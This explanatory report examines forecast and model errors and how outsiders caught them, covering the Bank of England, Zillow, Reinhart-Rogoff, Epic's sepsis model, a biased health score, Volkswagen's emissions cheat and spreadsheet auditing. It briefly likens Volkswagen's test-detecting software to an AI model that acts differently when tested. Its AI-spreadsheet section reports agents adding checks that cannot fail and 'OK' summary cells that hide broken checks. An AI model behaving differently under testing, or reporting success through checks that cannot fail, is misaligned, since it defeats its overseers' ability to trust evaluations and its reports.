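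The Bank's main defence is that everyone else was wrong too. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, examined this claim when he reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, measured the typical error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, using an average that gives extra weight to large misses:

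| Forecaster | 2015–19 (percentage points) | April 2021–September 2023 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's central bank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand's central bank | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway's central bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

These figures are evidence against the charge that the Bank of England was unusually bad at forecasting, but they don't rule out a flaw that it shared with other forecasters, of the kind that banks' risk models had before the financial crisis. The Bank's errors in forecasting UK inflation had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters. Bernanke accepts that any deficiencies in method were probably common to central banks in general.

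A simple benchmark has the same limitation. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. The Bank's own staff compared them with a model that uses only past inflation. Over 2015–25, that model's typical error one year ahead was about 20% larger than the Bank's, which gives the Bank a skill of about 0.17. Two and three years ahead, the errors were about equal, so the skill was zero. Yet for 2022–25, the two-year forecasts of both the Bank and the simple model were too low by 3.9 percentage points on average. Comparing a forecast with a benchmark shows whether the forecaster could easily have done better, but it doesn't reveal a bias that both share.

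The shocks also explain the peak of inflation better than they explain what followed. The Bank's two-year inflation forecasts since August 2021 have been almost 2 percentage points too low on average, even though energy prices fell faster after their peak than the Bank had assumed. Staff think workers got higher pay to make up for higher prices, which raised prices again, and that the Bank may have underestimated this effect. The errors seem to reflect a fault in the Bank's understanding of the economy as well as bad luck.

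### Why the Bank was slow to correct itself

Bernanke criticized the Bank's forecasting process more than the accuracy of its forecasts. Some key software was out of date, and staff often had to transfer results from one model to another by hand. The quarterly deadlines left them little time to maintain the models. He recommended that the Bank replace or thoroughly overhaul its central model, COMPASS.

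Staff also started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments, a habit that Bernanke calls incrementalism. Suppose the last forecast was 2% and the evidence now points to 6%. If staff close half the gap each quarter, they will forecast 4%, then 5%, then 5.5%, getting closer each time but staying too low. Each upward revision makes another likely, so statisticians can look for the habit by testing whether past revisions predict later ones. Bank staff found that past revisions did predict later ones for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence for inflation was weaker. This is consistent with Bernanke's criticism, although forecasters who overreact to news also make predictable revisions.

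David Stockton, another former Federal Reserve official, had made some of the same criticisms when he reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012. He objected to the "serial persistence" of its errors and to the lack of systematic analysis of them, according to Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*. In 2015 the Bank's own evaluation office found that the Bank consistently forecast too much unemployment. Over the following decade, its unemployment forecasts were still too high on average at every horizon, and a simple model based on past unemployment did better up to a year ahead. The forecasts were too high partly because, by convention, the Bank assumed during the pandemic that the government's support for furloughed workers would end on the announced date, even when an extension was widely expected. But its one-year forecasts were already 0.4 percentage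 points too high on average before the pandemic.

The Bank has a harder task than a weather service. A weather service gets 365 results a year for its next-day forecasts, while a decade gives the Bank only five non-overlapping periods for checking two-year forecasts. A bias in economic forecasts may also reverse before anyone can be sure it exists. From 2015 to 2019, the Bank's one-year forecasts of wage growth were too high by 0.5 points on average. If it had lowered all later forecasts by 0.5 points, its average error for 2022–25 would have grown from 2.7 points to 3.2, because wages were by then rising faster than it expected. Economic forecasters therefore need to know why a forecast is biased before they correct it.

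By 2026 the Bank had improved how COMPASS treats energy prices and had begun to review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. In January it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, with data and code that let outsiders repeat the tests. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method. The Bank's work on the labour market, where the tests found the clearest weaknesses, was still under way, and it plans further evaluations.

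One-sided errors had meanwhile returned, in the other direction. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, describes how the Bank repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecasts between February 2025 and February 2026. Taylor partly blames the path of interest rates that the Bank takes from financial markets, which was higher than traders really expected. Rates that high should have pushed forecast inflation below the 2% target. The forecasts still ended near the target, so they implicitly assumed extra spending, which never came. Taylor also notes that the Bank has built each forecast on the previous one.

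### Zillow's losses on houses

The American property website Zillow risked its own money on its forecasts through Zillow Offers, a programme that bought homes, renovated them and tried to resell them at a profit within months. In October 2021 the company stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*. On 2 November it announced that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce.

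Michigan Public (2021) reported that the programme had lost about $304 million in the third quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. According to RealTrends (2021), Zillow expected to lose between 5% and 7% on homes in the fourth quarter, a swing of about 12 percentage points from the second quarter. The homes it had left to sell were worth roughly $400,000 on average, and a 5% to 7% loss on a home of that value is $20,000 to $28,000.

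In Zillow Group's (2021) announcement, chief executive Rich Barton blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The loss must have come from something that affected many of the prices together, such as a wrong forecast for the whole market. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, and if it had misjudged each one independently by about 10%, the errors would have almost cancelled out, leaving an average error of about 0.1%. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reports that Bank of America examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had listed for sale and concluded that the overpayment was uneven across cities.

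A company that buys homes can also overpay systematically with an unbiased pricing model. Suppose the model values three identical $400,000 homes at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, and the company offers those amounts. The errors average zero, but the owner offered $420,000 is the most likely to sell. The company then mostly buys homes it has overvalued, and it never learns the resale value of homes whose owners refused.

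Zillow's accounts showed the problem within months, but the company had been buying homes too fast to check its valuations against sales. It sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, fewer than a third as many as it bought, so most of its recent valuations were still untested when it stopped buying. A company that limited its purchases until enough earlier homes had sold would have found the same error at a much lower cost.

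### What made quick correction possible

The four forecasters differed in how soon they could detect an error and in whether anyone had to respond to it.

| Forecaster | Outcomes arrive after | Independent measure | Available benchmark | Pressure to disclose misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Weeks | CDC figures | Older CDC figures | Little |
| Weather services | Hours or days | Weather observations | Today's weather or the seasonal average | Routine exchange of scores |
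| Bank of England | Up to three years | Official statistics | Past values of the same statistic | Regular reports, with fuller evaluation from 2026 |
| Zillow | Months | Resale prices | Recent sales nearby | Quarterly accounts |

Getting outcome data quickly did not ensure that forecasters corrected their errors. Google could have checked its estimates every week against an independent measure and a good benchmark, but its model erred in the same direction for two years. The Bank regularly published discussions of its misses, yet it still forecast too much unemployment for a decade after its own evaluators had pointed this out. Weather services do better largely because they make corrections as part of producing the next forecast, so nobody has to persuade others to make them first.

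Even an independent measure can change. Official estimates of British economic growth have undergone large revisions since the pandemic. The Bank of England's forecasts of current-quarter growth since August 2021 had a typical error of 0.5 percentage points when compared with the first official figures, but 1.4 points when compared with later ones. Forecasters therefore need to decide in advance which version of the data they will use to judge their forecasts.

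A duty to publish forecast errors also requires forecasts specific enough to be shown wrong. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenarios can help a committee prepare for different outcomes, but without probabilities it is hard to show that a set of them was wrong. The Bank's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) contained two scenarios alongside a central projection. It also reported that inflation in September had been 0.4 percentage points higher than the Bank projected in July, mainly because fuel prices had risen when the Bank expected them to fall.

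## Faults found when outsiders repeated the analysis

The Bank of England now publishes data and code so that outsiders can repeat the tests of its forecasts. Outsiders usually have less information. A graduate student who could not reproduce a famous study of government debt had to ask its authors for their spreadsheet. Researchers were able to find faults in two commercial health models because hospitals held both the models' scores and the patients' records. A university team's measurements of exhaust from cars on the road led to the discovery of Volkswagen's emissions software.

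### The spreadsheet behind a study of government debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared economic growth in 20 rich countries at different levels of government debt between 1946 and 2009. In the paper's results, growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of annual national output (GDP), but −0.1% when debt was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending after the financial crisis often cited the paper. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan.

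Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to repeat Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation and could not. They had put their data on a website but had not said exactly which series, years and methods they used. Robert Pollin, a professor at the university, at first assumed that the student was wrong and took about a month to change his mind, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet, and eleven days later Herndon, Pollin and their colleague Michael Ash posted a critique.

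In the journal version, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put average growth above the 90% line at 2.2%. They traced the difference to four things:

- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation left out several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt.
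- Every country had the same weight, whether its debt had been above 90% for one year or for 19.
- Someone copied New Zealand's figure as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

Because they had the spreadsheet, they could switch each of these on and off:

| What the calculation contains | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
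| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

The formula error lowers the growth figure by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on what else is in the calculation, while the omitted years and the equal weights together lower it by 1.9 points. The formula error still became the best-known fault, and the World Economic Forum attributed the negative growth figure to it.

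The missing years, the equal weighting of countries and the formula error have such a large combined effect because of New Zealand. Its debt was above 90% of GDP in five years, when its economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9%, 10.8% and −7.6%, an average of 2.6%. Leaving out the first four years leaves only the −7.6%. That would hardly matter if every year counted equally, because it would be one year among 96. But each country counts equally, and the formula error leaves only seven countries, so that one year makes up a seventh of the result and lowers the average from 1.4% to zero.

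Reinhart and Rogoff replied in two *New York Times* articles and a formal correction. They admitted the formula error, defended their weighting and said they had always relied more on medians, which extreme values affect less. But the medians contained the same errors. When Reinhart and Rogoff recalculated them with the missing data, median growth for countries with debt above 90% of GDP rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, compared with 2.9% in the group just below. According to Herndon and colleagues, Reinhart and Rogoff never explained why they had dropped the early postwar years for three countries but kept them for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of those four years.

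Both sides have a case on the weighting. Nineteen consecutive British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, as the critics concede, so counting each one fully gives Britain too much influence. But with complete data, weighting countries equally gives growth of 1.9%, close to the critics' figure. The sharp drop at 90% disappears with either weighting. Growth was still about a percentage point lower above 90% than just below it, but this doesn't show that debt slows growth, because recessions also push debt up.

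### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment makes survival more likely. More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the model did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and that no central system monitored how well it worked.

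Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis prediction model because their hospital had a licence for it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared its scores with the records of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

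In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model raised an alert for about 181 patients, only 22 of whom developed sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in good time to most of those 22, so the alert might have helped about five.

Epic had not miscalculated, as one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians responded, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, the score might jump at 12:15, and the patient might meet the formal definition of sepsis at 3:00. The model would then be credited with predicting sepsis almost three hours ahead, even though the doctor already suspected it.

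In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the model's accuracy depended on the timing of its scores, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis. When they also removed scores from after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of that fall may reflect how little information exists early in a hospital stay, but much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis.

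Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and that they had not tuned the model to their hospital. The company also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might have missed, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection about the threshold is weak, because the hospital's threshold of six was within the range Epic recommended and the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. The objection about tuning is better, because the model's accuracy did vary from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests put its AUC between 0.47 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*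 reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. But this variation also means that a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures without checking the model on its own patients.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records and which uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. The research group includes members of the original Michigan team. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time roughly in line with Epic's own figures, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

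In that study, doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version on almost 200,000 hospital visits without showing doctors the alerts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The 2021 dispute between Epic and its critics had also been partly about definitions.

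Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old version.

### A health score that predicted cost instead of illness

Unusually good access let researchers find the fault in the American healthcare model that used costs as a stand-in for illness. Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained the model's scores, the data used to calculate them and the patients' later health records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients for a programme of extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

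The model could predict cost accurately and still produce this gap. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a White patient but $1,600 on each illness of a Black patient, because Black patients have more trouble getting care. Among people with a predicted cost of $8,000, the White patients have four illnesses and the Black patients have five. The prediction is correct for both groups, so a backtest against actual costs would show no error.

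Average scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher on average than white patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 chronic illnesses each compared with 1.2. The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of patients who had the same score, using diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs to measure health independently of the score. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

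The researchers took the result to the model's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from more than 3.5 million patients and found the same bias. Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes how the two sides then found something better to predict, a combination of predicted cost and the predicted number of active chronic illnesses. On one measure, this removed more than 80% of the bias. Working together made this easier, because the hospital had detailed records of a few tens of thousands of patients, while the maker had the national data and control of the product.

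### Volkswagen's software and the official test

Volkswagen designed its diesel engine software to distort the emissions measurements that regulators used to judge its cars. The software controlled the engines and was not itself an analytical tool. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it detected the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

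In the United States, carmakers had to test new models before selling them and test cars again after production, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) writes in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for Congress, that none of these checks revealed a problem.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a car emits half the legal limit whenever it recognizes the test and 20 times the limit otherwise. A hundred official tests would average half the limit, with a very small margin of error. A second laboratory, even an independent and honest one, would get the same result because following the same procedure would trigger the same software. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test poses the same problem.

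The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of two Volkswagens and a BMW on American roads, rather than in a repeat of the official test. The Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. The BMW was able to meet it. If it had not, Volkswagen could have argued that any diesel would exceed the limit on the road.

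High emissions readings on the road did not reveal the cause, and Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. Regulators kept investigating and demanded an explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted what the software did, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen had installed it in nearly half a million American cars and, reportedly, 11 million worldwide.

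The EPA's failure to detect Volkswagen's cheating is harder to excuse because the agency had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973. Yet it still relied mostly on a test procedure that every carmaker knew in advance. A week after it accused Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices.

### What outsiders need, and how often they get it

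The outsiders needed very different amounts of access.

| Case | What they had | Independent measurement | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt study | The authors' working spreadsheet | None needed, because they reused the authors' data | The authors |
| Epic's sepsis model | Scores and patient records | Sepsis defined from clinical records | The hospital |
| Health-risk score | Scores, the data behind them and patient records | Diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs | The hospital |
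| Volkswagen | Cars | Emissions on the road | Hardly anyone |

Volkswagen's critics needed to see the least of the calculation because they could measure the harm directly. They could show that the cars polluted too much but not why, and regulators had to use their legal powers to get the explanation. Researchers who could see more of the calculation learned more about what had gone wrong. Herndon and colleagues could attribute each tenth of a percentage point of the error to a cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the fault lay in what the model predicted, so they also knew how to correct it.

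All the researchers were also free to publish. This was especially important for the sepsis model, because the people who tested it worked for one of Epic's customers. A contract that forbade customers to publish test results would have kept the finding inside one hospital.

Companies often withhold this kind of access, but it is hard to measure how often, because a researcher who is refused the data usually has no study to publish. Obermeyer and colleagues describe large-scale algorithms as typically proprietary, so that outsiders have to probe them without inside access. Researchers can, for instance, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Such experiments can show that a tool treats groups differently but rarely show why.

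Epic disputes that its model is closed, and told Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals can see its models and the documentation. If so, hundreds of hospitals had both the model and the patient records needed to test it, and secrecy was not the main obstacle. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. The Michigan researchers had much the same access as other customers, and differed mainly in using it to test the model and publishing what they found.

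## Spreadsheet audits and experiments on finding errors

Auditors have inspected working spreadsheets for errors since the 1990s, and experimenters have planted errors in other spreadsheets and asked people to find them. On average, participants found about 60% of the planted errors.

### Three ways to count errors

Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combined audits of 85 spreadsheets in use at organizations. The auditors, mostly from commercial firms, typically spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them. The press reported the same percentage after Poon, Lau and colleagues reviewed the research in *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (2023). beSpacific's *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* credits Poon and colleagues with the figure, but the figure may come from the older audits, which did not show that all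 the errors were critical. Poon and colleagues also found that researchers had studied testing and debugging more than design, and called for more work on preventing errors.

The share of individual cells with an error is much lower, between 1.2% and 2.5% in the few intensive audits that counted cells. A low error rate per cell can still produce a high share of spreadsheets with errors, because each spreadsheet has many cells. If each of n formulas has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 200 formulas and a 1% chance of error, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

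| Chance that a formula is wrong | Error-free with 20 formulas | Error-free with 200 formulas | Error-free with 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

Estimates of the chance that a spreadsheet is error-free should count only distinct formulas, because people copy a formula along a row and copy its error too. According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), an audit of 50 spreadsheets found that each error affected about ten cells on average. If 200 cells hold 20 distinct formulas, each used in ten cells and each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of an error-free spreadsheet is 82%. Treating all 200 cells as independent would put it at 13%, although the average share of wrong cells is 1% in both cases.

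Neither rate shows how much the errors matter. Powell, Lawson and Baker measured this in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008). They audited 25 spreadsheets from five organizations and discussed every suspicious item with the person who had built the spreadsheet. They raised 381 issues and confirmed 117 errors, all in 16 of the spreadsheets. They then corrected each error and recorded the change in the most important result that depended on it. Forty-seven errors had no effect on that result, another 47 changed it by less than 10%, and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest error exceeded $100 million.

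Many of the errors without effect were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell when that cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. These errors are harmless only until one of the two numbers changes. The sample may also make spreadsheets look more accurate than they generally are, because the builders volunteered ones they understood well and had a say in what counted as an error. Commercial audits could have the opposite bias if clients mostly pay for audits of spreadsheets that worry them.

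Even a large error in a result doesn't necessarily change a decision. If a company approves any project with a return above 10%, an error that raises the estimate from 9% to 11% changes the decision, but one that raises it from 15% to 20% doesn't. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets in financial reporting, reports an estimate from interviews with two professional auditors that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper" error, and acknowledges the lack of hard data. KPMG, by contrast, found errors in 91% of 22 spreadsheets, although it reportedly counted only errors that would matter to decision makers. The auditors evidently had different ideas of what matters. To measure the effect on decisions directly, auditors would have to record each decision, correct the spreadsheet and find out whether the organization would have decided differently.

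### What inspectors miss

The number of errors that auditors report depends partly on how thoroughly they search. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists seven sets of field audits that found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets. The most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%. In an earlier study, Powell and colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, but they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could not question its builder. If they found 60% of the errors, the true range would be 1.3% to 3.0%.

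The 60% comes from Panko's summary of nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one of Panko's own experiments, people working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, together they would miss only 0.37³, or 5%. The teams missed 17%, probably in part because some errors are hard for everyone to find. For example, if a person working alone found 95% of the easier half of the errors and 31% of the harder half, the average would still be 63%, but three people working independently would together find only 84%. Most of the gain from a team would then come from the harder errors, where Panko did find the largest improvements.

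Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but did not find more errors.

Omissions are especially hard to find because the inspector has to notice something that isn't there, such as a cost the builder forgot. In one task, participants had to price a wall built by a crew of two working three eight-hour days. Over half of their errors were omissions, and nearly all of these came from forgetting the number of workers, days or hours. Someone who checks only that the formulas are consistent with one another would accept a labour cost for one worker instead of two. The countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's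 average were easier to detect, because their data were in the spreadsheet and a reader could compare them with the range in the formula.

Auditing software also missed most of the planted errors in Anderson's experiment, catching 27%. In a later study, testers using such software did much worse on errors that developers had made by accident, which suggests that experiments with planted errors can overstate how well a method works in practice.

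Organizations can estimate how many errors remain by having two inspectors work separately and then comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with 15 on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors. If the second inspector also found half of all errors, there are 40 in total. Together they found 35, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same hard errors, but it is better than assuming that none remain. Panko regrets that the field audits did not include separate reports from each inspector. Powell and colleagues had two researchers audit each of the 25 spreadsheets independently, but then pooled their results.

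Panko writes that every empirical study has found spreadsheet builders overconfident, but does not say by how much their confidence exceeds their accuracy. In one unpublished study, researchers asked developers whether their spreadsheets contained errors. Some could not see how they could, given how much time they had spent on testing. When asked whether testing had taken 20% to 40% of their working time, they typically said that would be crazy.

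This confidence is understandable, because people see the errors they correct but not the ones they miss. A developer who fixes 12 of 20 errors can feel careful and may never learn of the other eight. Tennent and Partington (2024), in *How to review a spreadsheet*, advise accountants to have someone else review a spreadsheet, citing research by Panko in which people reviewing their own work found only 34% to 69% of the errors.

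### The missing COVID-19 cases of 2020

Contact tracers in England did not promptly receive the details of 15,841 people who tested positive for COVID-19 between 25 September and 2 October 2020. An Excel spreadsheet used to process the results had reached its maximum number of rows, and cases beyond that limit were left out. According to *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020), the delayed cases made up 15% to 20% of all cases in that period.

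This was a large-scale omission. Every case still in the spreadsheet could have been correct, so checking cells one by one might have revealed nothing. The error was also systematic, because a row limit can only lower the number of cases. Comparing the number of positive results that went into the file with the number that came out would have exposed the error on the first day.

The loss gave Fetzer and Graeber a natural experiment. The effect of contact tracing is normally hard to isolate because the places and times being compared differ in many other ways. Here, a technical fault had delayed tracing more in some areas than in otherwise comparable ones, and they used this difference to estimate how the delay affected the spread of the disease. In the *Non-Technical Summary* of their work, Graeber says the estimated effects were so large that effective tracing may matter even more than they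 had thought. However, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of pandemic measures, describes the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive, even though the review includes a high-quality natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, which may be this one.

Comparing totals would have caught many other spreadsheet failures. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 publicly reported cases from 1995 to 2026. In 71 of them, someone had written a wrong formula, entered a wrong value or made a mistake in moving data. Crypto.com, for example, paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and did not notice for seven months because nobody compared the payment with the intended refund. Thorne and Collins recommend checking the number of rows, the units and the totals before using a result, and comparing the output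 with an independent source. These checks take minutes, compared with days for a full audit. The collection overrepresents severe failures, so it cannot show how often such checks would help with ordinary errors.

### AI systems that check and build spreadsheets

AI systems tested on planted errors perform similarly to the participants in the human experiments. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 AI models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 errors. The best model found all 12, the worst found two, and the average was eight (67%). Many models caught faulty formulas but overlooked a price of 50 that should have been 500. In a harder test, the models had to correct formulas for classifying triangles. Two of the four errors were formulas that returned the wrong side of the triangle, and no model detected or fixed either.

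*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight newer models on 100 faulty workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, without telling them where the errors were. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly changed about 50% of the cells that needed changing but fully repaired only 12 workbooks. It corrected 87% of the cells affected by wrong signs, 40% of those affected by double counting and 27% of those affected by wrong averages. Full repair is a strict standard, because a single remaining error counts as failure. A person with a 60% chance of finding each error would find all of them in only 8% of workbooks with five independent errors.

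AI systems also build spreadsheets, which changes the kinds of errors reviewers need to look for. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 AI agents to build financial models from written instructions. The most accurate agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty. Among the leading agents, 85% of failures came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, and 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For example, some agents built models that paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. A reviewer who checks only the formulas might miss such errors, so reviewers also have to compare the spreadsheet with the original request.

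Different agents sometimes misread a question in the same way. In one task, seven agents gave the company's total share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash flow from it, 26.4 million.

The agents often added their own checks, but many of these could not fail. One agent forecast a figure as the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest figures from those years, which is true of any average. Another built a summary cell that showed "OK" unless one of the checks returned the word "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check broke and returned an Excel error message. Poeltl and colleagues found summary cells with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks, where they could give reviewers unjustified confidence.

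Other faults appear only when someone reuses the spreadsheet. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) tested an older tool based on GPT-4o on eight simple problems. Seven of the spreadsheets were sound. In the eighth, the daily costs were correct, but the tool had entered them as fixed numbers instead of formulas, so they would not have updated if a user changed the prices.

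AI systems seem better at checking whether a spreadsheet follows explicit rules, such as stating units. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the agents' workbooks against 109 such rules. It missed 3.4% of the violations the researchers had planted and 11.1% of those that human experts found in the agents' workbooks, so testing with planted errors again made the checker look better than it was on real work. The researchers compared the final numbers with known answers rather than relying on the checker to decide whether they were right. An organization that asks an AI system to build a new model usually has no such answers, so it needs another independent figure for comparison, such as last year's actual costs or a small case worked out by hand.

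## Experiments on people advised by a faulty system

The participants in the spreadsheet experiments knew they were looking for errors, but someone who asks an AI system for advice usually has a decision to make and no particular reason to suspect a fault. To study this situation, researchers give some people wrong or slanted advice and compare their decisions with those of people who get sound advice or none.

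Researchers usually measure reliance in cases where a person's first answer differs from the system's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines *over-reliance* as the share of wrong suggestions that the person switches to, and *under-reliance* as the share of correct suggestions that the person doesn't switch to. Suppose a manager disagrees with an advisor on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the advisor is right on 14 of them. The manager switches on 10 of those 14 and on 4 of the other 6. Under-reliance is 4/14, or 29%, and over-reliance is 4/6, or 67%. The manager ends up with 12 right answers instead of 6, so a person can accept most of an advisor's errors and still do better than they would alone.

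### Clinicians with older or simulated systems

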